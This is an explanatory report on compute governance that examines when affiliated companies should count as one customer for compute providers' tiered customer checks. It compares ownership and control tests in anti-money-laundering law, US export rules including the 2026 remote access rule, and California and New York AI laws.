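# When Affiliated Firms Count as One Compute Customer: The 25 Percent, 50 Percent and Accounting-Control Tests

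## Why a compute provider must decide which firms are one customer

In AI policy, compute means the computing power used to train and run AI models. A compute provider is a firm that supplies this power, usually by renting out time on specialized chips in its own data centers. Researchers and some governments want providers to check who their customers are, and to check more thoroughly as a customer uses more compute. Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide when legally separate companies in the same corporate group count as one customer.

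A compute provider could borrow from three established tests. Under anti-money-laundering law, banks look for the people who own at least 25 percent of a company. US sanctions and export controls also restrict companies that are at least 50 percent owned by restricted parties. Accounting standards require a parent company to report its finances together with those of the firms it controls.

### Renting compute, and checks that grow with volume

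Training an advanced model takes a data center with tens of thousands of specialized chips, and the upfront cost leads many developers to rent. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, call this Infrastructure as a Service. The provider supplies the hardware and the customer decides what to run on it. They exclude services that offer only a finished model, but include companies such as Meta that mostly supply compute to themselves. Export-control lawyers call the same trade "remote access", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) defines as using chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips.

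Compute providers are convenient for regulators to work through because they already know whom they bill and how much hardware each account has used, and they can cut accounts off. Heim and colleagues compare this role to that of airlines, which keep passenger records and refuse boarding in specified cases.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) took the idea of customer checks from banking and proposed starting thorough checks at a compute threshold. They argue that the models most likely to have dangerous capabilities also tend to need the most computation to train, so the government should be able to identify developers who buy very large amounts. The provider can apply the threshold without looking at anyone's code or data, because it bills by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations.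 The burden would also be small. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, and expected it to cover only a handful of models at the time.

They concede that compute is a rough proxy. Some small models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons despite falling far below the threshold, and better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. They propose that the government revise the threshold regularly.

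A scheme of this kind sorts customers into due diligence tiers, with fuller checks once a customer's compute passes a set threshold. In the version Egan and Heim sketch, every customer gets a light check, and customers above the threshold get a full one covering the firm's directors, its beneficial owners (the individuals who ultimately own or control it), the purpose of the compute and any later change in use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which providers must refuse compute above the threshold to any user they have not verified.

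### How a group slips under the line

US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers have avoided this by breaking large sums into smaller ones across accounts or days, which is called structuring. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try it too, by splitting one large project into pieces that each stay below the reporting threshold for compute. A corporate group has an easier method, because it can keep the project whole and buy the compute through several affiliates that look like separate customers.

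Suppose a rule requires full checks on any customer whose rented chips exceed 12,000,000 TPP. TPP, total processing performance, is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum over all of them. (The figure comes from a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though that rule adds up what a data center provides to all companies from certain countries and sets no limit per customer.) The National Law Review (2026) puts Nvidia's H100 chip at 15,832 TPP, so a customer needs 758 of them to cross the line. Now let two sister firms, owned by the same parent, rent 400 each:

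- each firm alone: 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP
- both together: 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP

Both sister firms get the full check if the provider counts them as a group, but neither does if it counts each firm separately. Early warnings help only a little. Egan and Heim recommend alerts when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and each sister firm is at about 53 percent, which sets off only the lower alert. Four sister firms with 200 chips each would be at about 26 percent and set off neither.

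A group that can present itself as two customers also doubles any per-customer allowance, unless the rule-maker counts its members together. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, for example, let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, according to the National Law Review. The US government formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

Egan and Heim think providers already know who their largest customers are, because chips are scarce, developers want them in one tightly connected cluster, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team. They also expect most users to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. If they are right, the grouping decision will rarely matter for ordinary customers, and several related accounts that each sit at half the threshold will look odd. But the provider has to know that the accounts are related. Egan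 and Heim assign that job to fraud prevention, which providers probably already use to catch one entity posing as several customers. Sister firms would all pass a fraud check, because each has its own registration number, its own directors and a true name. The provider still lacks a rule for when two genuine companies count as one customer.

A customer can also split its compute use across providers, so that no single provider can count all of it. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, subject to antitrust law. But two providers comparing customer lists will not match subsidiaries with different names unless both have recorded the corporate group the subsidiaries belong to. A provider must also count its own affiliates. Heim and colleagues warn against letting an AI company escape the rules by labeling its usage as internal.

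### Shares, votes and control

To tell whether two companies are connected, a provider has to know who owns them and who runs them, who may be different people. A share is a unit of ownership that normally carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings. The most important vote is usually the election of the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the managers. In most companies, therefore, anyone with more than half of the votes can choose the board and through it decide what the company does. Control means this power to decide, however a person gets it.

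A stake is the portion of a company that someone holds. A direct stake is held in the holder's own name, and an indirect stake is held through another company. For example, if Ana owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 45 percent of an AI lab, she has an indirect stake in the lab. The size of that stake depends on the method of calculation. A subsidiary is a company that another company controls. Two firms are under common control when the same person controls both and neither owns the other. Affiliate is the broadest term and covers any firm linked to another by ownership or control, though the test for that link varies by rule.

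In a simple company, votes are proportional to shares, so a holder of 30 percent of the shares has 30 percent of the votes. Founders often arrange to have a larger percentage of the votes than of the shares. Suppose outside investors hold 900 class A shares with one vote each, and the founder holds 100 class B shares with ten votes each. The founder owns 10 percent of the shares but has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6 percent, so the investors cannot outvote her on anything decided by a simple majority.

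A provider would treat this as the investors' company if it counted shares, but as hers if it counted votes. A shareholder with less than half the votes can also have control if the other shareholders are too scattered to act together, and an outsider can have it through a contract that grants the right to make particular decisions.

Providers and sellers may soon hold much of this information. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that chip exporters collect the names of high-risk buyers' parent companies, beneficial owners, directors and significant shareholders, along with shareholding percentages. They note that buyers who want to evade controls often hide behind shell companies, and that automated screening depends on the quality of its data. Even with complete and accurate records, someone must still choose the shareholding percentage,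 or the kind of control, at which two firms count as one customer.

### Three tests written for other questions

The 25 percent threshold comes from efforts to stop criminals from moving money through companies that conceal them. A bank that opens an account for a company has to learn which people are behind it. The US Treasury's definition, as quoted by Egan and Heim in 2023, is that a beneficial owner is any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. Applying the definition produces a list of people, which may include several shareholders or, if ownership is widely spread, none. The definition does not determine whether two companies with a beneficial owner in common should be grouped, so a provider that wants to use it for grouping has to add a rule for that.

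Regulators wrote the 50 percent test to decide whether restrictions on a listed party should also apply to a firm it owns. A listed party is a person or firm that a government has named on a sanctions or export-control list. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, extended its Entity List restrictions to any company that listed entities own by at least 50 percent, alone or together. It chose that figure to match longstanding Treasury practice and limit extra work for businesses, according to the Federal Register (2025). Liu (2025), in *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure*, reported that the rule was meant to stop listed companies from obtaining restricted technology through their subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and PolicyRisk's *New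 Rules Snag Affiliates of Sanctioned Entities in Export Web* gives 10 January 2027 as the new end date.

This test starts from a listed party. If the parent of our two sister firms is not listed, they inherit no restriction from it, and the test as written gives no result for them. To use the test on ordinary customers, a rule-maker would have to let any common owner take the place of the listed party.

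Consolidation, the reporting of a parent and the firms it controls as one economic unit, protects investors and lenders. Without it, a parent could move its debts into a subsidiary, publish only its own accounts and look healthier than it is. Accountants therefore use control to decide which firms belong in one set of accounts, and the international standards set no fixed percentage for it. This is the closest of the three questions to the provider's, but it is about money, specifically whose assets and debts a reader should see together.

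Nobody wrote any of these tests to determine who directs an AI training run, meaning the person or small group who decides whether a run starts, what model it should produce, when it stops and what happens to the result. That person may own no shares, and an investor who would collect most of the profits may never have heard of the run. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who the contractual customer is and who ultimately benefits from the computing. Both questions are sensible for compliance with that rule, but the person who directs the training may be neither the customer nor the beneficiary.

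### Two errors and two standards

A provider can make two kinds of mistake. One is a false merge, which treats two firms as one customer when different people direct their AI training. For example, an investment fund might own 55 percent of a company that trains weather models and 55 percent of another that trains models for drug discovery. The fund votes in both board elections but leaves the research to each company's staff. Adding the two companies' chips together puts each into a stricter tier because of the other company's work, which it doesn't know about. If the provider explains its reasons, it may also reveal one company's usage to the other.

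A missed merge happens when a provider treats two firms as separate customers even though the same people direct their training. Suppose the founder with the class B shares sets up a second company structured the same way, and each company rents 400 H100s. She owns 10 percent of each, so a provider that counts only shares, whether at 25 or at 50 percent, does not identify her as an owner of either. Her engineers can then work on one project with 800 chips while both accounts stay in the lower tier.

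The harm from each error depends on what the higher tier requires. If it requires more documents and a call with a compliance officer, a false merge is a nuisance, and a rule-maker could accept many of them to avoid a single missed merge. But under the refusal rule in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a false merge could leave a legitimate lab without compute until the provider has verified an unrelated company.

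The three tests can be judged by two standards, which correspond only partly to these errors. The first is fit, meaning how often the firms a test groups together really have the same people directing their training, and how often the firms it keeps apart do not. The second is resistance to evasion once the threshold is public, which depends on how much the people in charge must give up to get below it. A test may fit today's companies well and still be easy to evade, if an owner at 50 percent can sell a small amount of stock to a friend and keep the same control.

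The officials behind the remote access rule had this in mind when they asked for ownership checks that would stop companies from avoiding it "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as the National Law Review quotes them. But it can be hard to tell whether a restructuring is an evasion. In 2020, after the United States had put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, Huawei sold its smartphone brand Honor to a consortium that included the Chinese government. Honor has never been on the list. A congressional report that Liu cites treated the sale as an example of companies restructuring "potentially" to get around US restrictions. The qualifier is fair, because the share register could look the same whether or not Huawei kept a say over Honor by some other route. If it did, treating the two firms as separate customers would be a missed merge. If the sale ended Huawei's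 say entirely, it changed who directs Honor, and a test that still joined the firms would produce a false merge.

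## Finding which affiliate rules already apply to compute

Several laws about AI chips and AI developers already contain a test for when one company is linked to another. The one that bears most directly on compute providers is a US export control, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so in early December 2026 it was already binding but could still change after public comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the comment deadline and lists the method of adding up compute among the points worth commenting on.

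### How the Remote Access rule works

BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology, so it attached the rule to chips. Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. An exporter who is aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing it. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries are China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

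The rule also binds the data center's operator after the chips arrive. Suppose a data center in Japan buys chips lawfully, serves only local customers for a year and then rents 800 H100s to a company from Shanghai. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats this change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a license even though no chip has left the building. Operators must therefore track which customers are restricted for as long as they hold the chips. A data center inside the United States has no such duty under section 744.24. The National Law Review notes that chips installed there have never been exported, so the same Shanghai company could rent them without triggering this license requirement.

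The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond the company that signs the rental contract. According to the rule's preamble, as Holland & Knight quotes it, they cover an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. No ownership link is necessary, so if a Singapore contractor with only local shareholders trains a model to a Chinese client's order, the contractor's chips count toward the threshold. This part of the rule comes closest to addressing who directs the training, but it also covers a contractor that merely supplies a finished model to a Chinese client, who may have had no say in how it was trained.

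### Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters

BIS has used the ultimate-parent test in its chip controls since October 2023. It wanted to stop companies from restricted countries buying chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). A Singapore subsidiary is restricted under this test if the company at the top of its ownership chain is in Beijing.

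The export regulations do not appear to define "ultimate parent", though the new rule defines "aggregate TPP" and "linked data centers". Law firms' client alerts summarize those two definitions but paraphrase "ultimate parent" in different ways. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a restricted company as one "ultimately owned by" a company headquartered in a restricted country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies that individuals or entities in restricted countries own or control. Holland & Knight thinks a note on customer checks seems to widen the term from ownership to control.

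Older wording in the regulations suggests that "ultimate parent" may not simply mean the majority owner. In 2024 BIS clarified how it would review license applications under section 744.23, an earlier control on the same chips. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) reports that BIS would presume denial where the ultimate parent had its headquarters in a restricted country, and presume approval for end users from the United States and certain partner countries, provided that they were not majority-owned by such an entity. If the two terms meant the same thing, BIS would have had little reason to use both. But the inference is weak, because regulators sometimes use two phrases for one idea.

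The choice matters for any firm without a majority owner. Suppose a Shenzhen company holds 40 percent of a Malaysian AI company and thousands of small investors hold the rest. The small investors rarely vote, so the Shenzhen company picks the board every year. The Malaysian company has no parent and is unrestricted on an ownership reading, but on a control reading the Shenzhen company is its ultimate parent, and every chip the Malaysian company rents counts toward the 12,000,000.

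Individual owners cause a different difficulty because the test concerns companies. Suppose an engineer living in Shanghai personally owns all of a Singapore company. No other company owns it, so its ultimate parent is in Singapore, even though a person in China controls it. Lawyers seem to have noticed the problem before the new rule came out. When BIS confirmed in June 2026 that the headquarters control applied worldwide, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to look into ultimate beneficial ownership.

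The undefined term "ultimate parent" can also work in a company's favor. The Remote Access rule introduced a license requirement for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but BIS exempts recipients whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the supplier files monthly reports. Whoever defines the term should expect a joint venture in Singapore with a 40 percent American shareholder to argue that it means control under this exemption, and one with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder to argue that it means majority ownership under section 744.24.

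### Ownership or control, with no percentage

BIS deals with some of these cases through the customer checks. Under Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1), an exporter must obtain information about how the foreign data center checks its own customers. Those checks must cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries. "Persons" includes individuals, so a check on the Singapore company would reveal the engineer in Shanghai.

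The stated aim of the checks is to prevent avoidance through restructurings and spinoffs, which the headquarters test alone would not do. In a restructuring, the owners of a Beijing group could create a holding company in Singapore, swap their shares for shares in it, and move the head office there. In a spinoff, a Beijing parent could give the shares of its Singapore AI subsidiary to its own shareholders, leaving the subsidiary with no parent. In both cases the same people would still own the lab, but the headquarters at the top of the chain would be in Singapore. An operator who looked only for the ultimate parent would find an unrestricted customer, and would need to check who owns it to find the people in Beijing.

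The note sets no percentage for ownership. Under a literal reading, a Chinese investor with half a percent of a Dutch company has "direct ownership" of part of it, and the data center's checks should reveal the investor. BIS could have used the 50 percent figure from its 2025 rule on affiliates of listed parties, which is now suspended. An exporter who learns of a holding of half a percent or 15 percent still has to work out what to do with the information. The license requirement depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and a 15 percent shareholder is not ordinarily a parent company.

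If the data center declines to provide enough information or cannot, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the matter before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts for data center capacity may not entitle suppliers and operators to the information they now need, and suggests that the contracts may need amending. Operators have a strong reason to collect ownership data on everyone, including companies that turn out to have no connection with a restricted country. This may be the rule's most useful by-product for tiered checks, since a provider that has traced each customer's owners for export purposes can compare them across accounts with little extra work.

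### More than half of a data center's compute

Section 744.23(a)(3) has existed since 2023 and requires a license for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a restricted country. Companies commonly took this to cover only chips being shipped to such an entity. In the preamble to the Remote Access rule, BIS says the phrase has always been broader than that. According to BIS, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the section also covers chips in a data center where a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user".

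The 50 percent here is a share of use. It has nothing to do with the 50 percent of ownership in sanctions law, although a busy compliance officer could easily confuse the two. The two sections can also give opposite answers for the same customer, as two data centers filled with H100 chips show:

- A data center has 2,000 chips and a restricted company rents 800 of them. That is 12,665,600 TPP, so section 744.24 applies. It is also only 40 percent of the data center's compute, so the company is not the primary user under section 744.23.
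- A data center has 600 chips and a restricted company rents 400. That is 6,332,800 TPP, well below the threshold of section 744.24. But the company uses 67 percent of the compute, and section 744.23 applies.

Suppose two subsidiaries of the same Beijing parent each rent 200 chips in the smaller data center. Each uses a third of the compute, so neither is the primary user, although their parent's group uses two thirds. BIS wrote of "an entity of concern" in the singular and did not explain whether the operator should combine the subsidiaries' use. The word "indirectly" in the same passage refers to a restricted company that buys chips through someone else. An operator might stretch it to cover a parent that uses compute through two subsidiaries, but it is unclear whether a court would.

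BIS claims that the section always had this meaning and that some past arrangements therefore broke the law. It advises companies with such arrangements to disclose violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable".

### Whether separate customers add up

A more basic question is whether the 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Suppose a data center outside the United States serves three unrelated companies from China, each renting 300 H100s. Each company has access to 4,749,600 TPP, and together they have 14,248,800. The operator needs a license if it must add them up, but not if it may count each customer separately.

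Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule does not clearly resolve whether the threshold applies to each company separately or to all covered companies combined. Other firms describe the threshold as though the answer were settled. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at one data center or across linked ones, and Holland & Knight also refers to restricted companies in the plural when describing what a data center provides. BIS's own wording supports both readings. Its summary of the rule refers to data centers that supply significant volumes of compute "to companies" from the restricted countries, but the background section a few pages later uses "to or for an entity".

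Adding up the computing power used by all customers from the restricted countries probably fits the rule's purpose better. BIS wants to keep large amounts of computing power from these companies, and it tries to stop operators from splitting capacity between buildings. It counts linked data centers as one if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, even where the only link is digital. It would be odd to combine the buildings and then let ten Chinese customers each use just under 12,000,000 TPP in them. But the combined reading would also require a license for a data center that serves many small Chinese customers, none of whom could train an advanced model. Requiring that license would do little for the stated aim of restricting advanced training.

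The two readings affect affiliates very differently. If an operator adds up all restricted customers, it needs to know only whether each firm is restricted, not whether any of them are related. Two sister firms owned by the same Beijing parent gain nothing by renting separately, because the operator would count them together even if they were unrelated. If the operator counts customers separately, the result depends on whether firms are related, and the rule has no test for that, since the headquarters test links a firm to a country and not to other firms.

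Either reading excludes unrestricted groups from the calculation. If the two sister firms have a French parent and no Chinese clients, their compute never counts toward the 12,000,000, however much they rent. A rule-maker who wants stricter checks for large customers in general can't use section 744.24 unchanged, because it never requires an operator to count the firms of an ordinary corporate group together.

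Aggregate TPP also does not account for rental time, so a customer who rents 800 H100s for an afternoon has access to the same TPP as one who rents them for a year. If one sister firm uses 400 H100s by day and another uses the same 400 by night, their combined total is 6,332,800 TPP counted by chip, but 12,665,600 counted by customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says only that companies will have to devise a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across their customers, and recommends that they document the method. A scheme that counts chip-hours, such as the one Egan and Heim proposed, would avoid this ambiguity because each hour of each chip has one user.

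### The February deadline and the doubt about authority

Operators have little time to settle these questions. A data center that already provided a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies before the rule came out must obtain a license within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that an operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. BIS did not expressly define "significant". WilmerHale thinks BIS meant the 12,000,000 threshold, which would leave operators with the same uncertainty about which customers to add together.

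BIS may also lack the legal power to impose all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs exports, and BIS used to advise that a provider of computing capacity fell outside the regulations because it shipped nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend its authority to access through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that officials had apparently believed they needed to change the statute. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November.

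BIS can reply that it regulates chips that exporters ship and treats a new use of those chips as a transfer. In its press release, BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. That argument is strongest for new shipments, where an exporter sends goods abroad knowing how the buyer will use them. It is weaker for the 90-day requirement, which applies to services that data centers were already providing with chips they already had. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a license would lift. If a court narrowed the rule, the headquarters test would still apply to ordinary chip sales, where BIS's authority is much less controversial. Cloud operators, however, might then have no federal reason to trace their customers' owners.

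### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed checks on cloud customers that included an ownership percentage. The proposed rule, whose long title begins *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. For a corporate customer, the provider would have had to identify each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who had substantial control of the company or owned at least 25 percent of it.

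The identity checks would have applied to foreign customers of any size, so the department did not need a rule for combining accounts to reach a threshold. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, a duty that depended on the model's technical characteristics. Like the banking definition, the scheme had no rule for grouping two labs with the same beneficial owner.

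The department took comments on the proposal until late April 2024 but had issued no final rule by mid-2025, so the proposal imposed no duties at that point. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports, but not the 2021 order that called for the identity checks. Providers should check the Federal Register for later action.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule counted

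BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The rule, now rescinded, is still useful to study because it counted differently for two kinds of customer.

Small buyers had a yearly allowance of 26,900,000 TPP. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes it as an allowance for "any individual ultimate consignee", the export-law term for the party abroad that finally receives the goods. Exporters could split the allowance across any number of shipments, so a single consignee could receive up to 1,699 H100s a year. Mondaq's description mentions no requirement to combine consignees in the same corporate group, and on that basis five sister firms could have received 8,495 chips without a license.

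BIS counted a large operator's computing power across its whole corporate group. A company could apply for a single approval to build data centers around the world, in return for limits on where it put its chips. Companies from certain allied countries could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside a group of approved countries. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces customs and trade regulations, the calculation covered chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". The BIS list of conditions also barred the approved company, "to include all subsidiary and parent entities", from training the most advanced models outside the allied countries without permission.

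This wording still has a gap for sister firms. If their parent applied, both would count as its subsidiaries. If one sister applied, the group would include that firm, its parent and its own subsidiaries, but not the other sister. BIS may have meant "all subsidiary entities" to include the parent's other subsidiaries, but a company that wanted a lower total would have read the phrase to exclude them. The condition also counted only chips that the group owned, so it would have left out compute rented from an outside provider.

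BIS probably had a practical reason for the difference. An exporter selling a few hundred chips to a small firm cannot easily find out what all the firm's affiliates have bought, whereas a company asking for a worldwide approval can list its own subsidiaries. A compute provider with due diligence tiers is in between, since it knows what it sells to each customer but has to learn from customers who their affiliates are.

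### Affiliates in California and New York

California and New York both define "affiliate" in their laws on developers of the most advanced AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under SB 53, a company's affiliates are those that control it, are controlled by it or are under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. Sister firms are therefore affiliates of each other, a point the AI Diffusion Rule left open.

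The accounting-control definition sets no ownership percentage, so an owner with 49 percent of the shares and a reliable majority of the votes at every meeting can't avoid it by claiming to fall below a threshold. The drawback is that an outsider often cannot verify control, and a company has room to dispute a link.

SB 53's strictest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is a developer of frontier models that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in annual revenue. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train one. Suppose two sister firms each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model. The model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the threshold, yet on a literal reading neither firm used enough compute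 to be a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, since the firms are plainly training one model together. But the legislature applied its definition of affiliate only to revenue, when applying it to compute as well would have closed the gap.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 targeted developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. After negotiations with the governor, lawmakers replaced this spending threshold with a revenue threshold like California's and adopted a similar definition of affiliate, which also relies on control and sets no percentage.

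Both laws place their duties on developers, so neither requires a compute provider to group its customers. But a large developer has to identify its affiliates to know whether it has crossed the $500 million threshold, and a provider could ask for a list of them when the developer opens an account.

| Rule | Status | Affiliate test | Is affiliates' compute added together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.24, license requirement | In force since 19 November 2026; comments close 19 January 2027 | Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country; no percentage | Unclear for restricted customers: WilmerHale reads it as a combined total, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer as unresolved. Never for unrestricted groups |
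| Section 744.24, customer checks (Note 3) | In force since 19 November 2026 | Direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in those countries; no percentage | No; the checks only identify owners |
| Section 744.23(a)(3) | In force since 2023; BIS's November 2026 reading is contested | Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent; a remote user must take more than 50 percent of a data center's compute | Not stated |
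| Commerce proposal on cloud customers | Proposed January 2024; no final rule by mid-2025 | Individuals with at least 25 percent or substantial control | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance | Never enforced; rescinded 19 November 2026 | None in the allowance as Mondaq describes it; counted per ultimate consignee | No, on that description |
| AI Diffusion Rule, approved data center operators | Never enforced; rescinded 19 November 2026 | Subsidiary and parent entities; no percentage | Yes, for chips the group owns; unclear for sister firms |
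| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Control, including common control; no percentage | No; affiliates' revenue is added |
| New York RAISE Act | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 | Control, including common control; no percentage | No; affiliates' revenue is added |

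## Drawing the ownership chart and calculating indirect stakes

To apply any of these tests, a provider needs a chart of the ownership behind each account. Drawing one means choosing how far up to trace, which date to use, how to calculate a stake held through another company, and whether to start from the top company or from the person above it. Two providers with identical records can reach different percentages if they choose differently.

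### The example group

A founder, X, owns most of an AI developer, P. Both have stakes in other companies, and all six companies rent chips from the same provider:

- X owns 55 percent of P and all of F.
- P owns 60 percent of A, 10 percent of B, 49 percent of C and 26 percent of D.
- A owns 45 percent of B.

No other shareholder of C has more than 1 percent. D's only other shareholder has the remaining 74 percent. Every share in the group carries one vote. P rents 300 H100s, A 250, B 200, C 300, D 200 and F 150.

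No single account rents close to the 758 chips needed to cross a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, but the six accounts together rent 1,400 chips, or 22,164,800 TPP.

### From each account up to a person

The provider starts with the account holders, the only companies it knows about. It asks each one to name its shareholders and directors and to state how many votes each shareholder holds. If a shareholder is a company, the provider asks the same questions about that company, and continues until every chain ends in a person, a government or a company with no large shareholder. B's chains run through A and P to X, and F's chain leads directly to her.

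The chart needs a separate column for votes because they can differ widely from shares. The holding company of Sweden's Wallenberg family, for example, held about 95 percent of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux with less than 7 percent of the equity (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000, *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*). Directors also matter. *How Are U.S. Family Firms Controlled?* (Villalonga and Amit, 2009) treats having more board seats than its votes would justify as a separate way for a family to gain control, alongside agreements that transfer one shareholder's votes to another.

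The provider should also record small stakes. If its form asked only about shareholders with 25 percent or more, B would name A and leave out P's direct 10 percent, which determines whether P's total stake in B is above or below half. The European Union's new anti-money-laundering rules, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), address this problem by requiring companies to take account of all shareholdings at every level.

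That regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, also contains a good template for the provider's form. A company with several layers above it must describe the whole structure to banks and other businesses that have to run money-laundering checks, giving the name and any identification number of each entity and the size of each stake. Compute providers don't have to run these checks, but they can ask for the same description in the rental contract.

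All the answers should describe ownership on the same day. If P sold its majority in A in February, a chart that combined A's answers from January with B's from April would show a group that never existed. The EU regulation gives companies 28 days to report a change of beneficial owner and requires them to check their records at least once a year. A provider could adopt the same intervals and also redraw the chart whenever a customer's compute nears the next tier.

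### What registers can confirm

A customer that wants to stay in the lower tier has a reason to leave things out of its answers, so the provider needs another source to check them against. Public registers have become less useful for this in the EU and somewhat more reliable in the UK. The United States has no federal public register of owners.

US companies no longer have to report their owners to the federal government. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the change on 11 August 2026, along with a plan to delete what US persons had already reported. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, say it took effect on 14 August. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. The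 Treasury never made these reports public, so a compute provider could not have checked X's companies against them even before the change.

A 2018 directive required EU countries to open their beneficial ownership registers to everyone, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022 on privacy grounds. At least eight countries immediately closed their registers to the public, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Fourteen kept them formally open, though often with fees, identity checks or one-by-one downloads. Under a 2024 directive, members of the public must now show a "legitimate interest" to get access. Abbott Pugh's *Two months on* (2026) reports that the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 countries in September 2026 because they had not declared that their access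 rules were complete. By 25 November, only Austria of those countries had put new rules into effect.

The directive presumes that people who may do business with a company have a legitimate interest, which seems to include compute providers. In Ireland, however, this presumption holds only for someone acting to prevent money laundering or terrorist financing, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Implements New Rules Regarding Third-Party Access To Beneficial Ownership Registers*. A provider that wants to sort customers into tiers because of AI risks probably doesn't meet that condition.

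ALTIUS's *Can Anyone Access The UBO Register?* (2026) reports that in Belgium, an outsider whose application succeeds can see the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and the extent of the interest, but not the share register or shareholders' agreement that would prove that interest. Small shareholders are also becoming harder to identify. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), issued on 3 September in a Latvian case, ruled out unconditional online access to the personal data of all shareholders in public limited companies, including minority shareholders.

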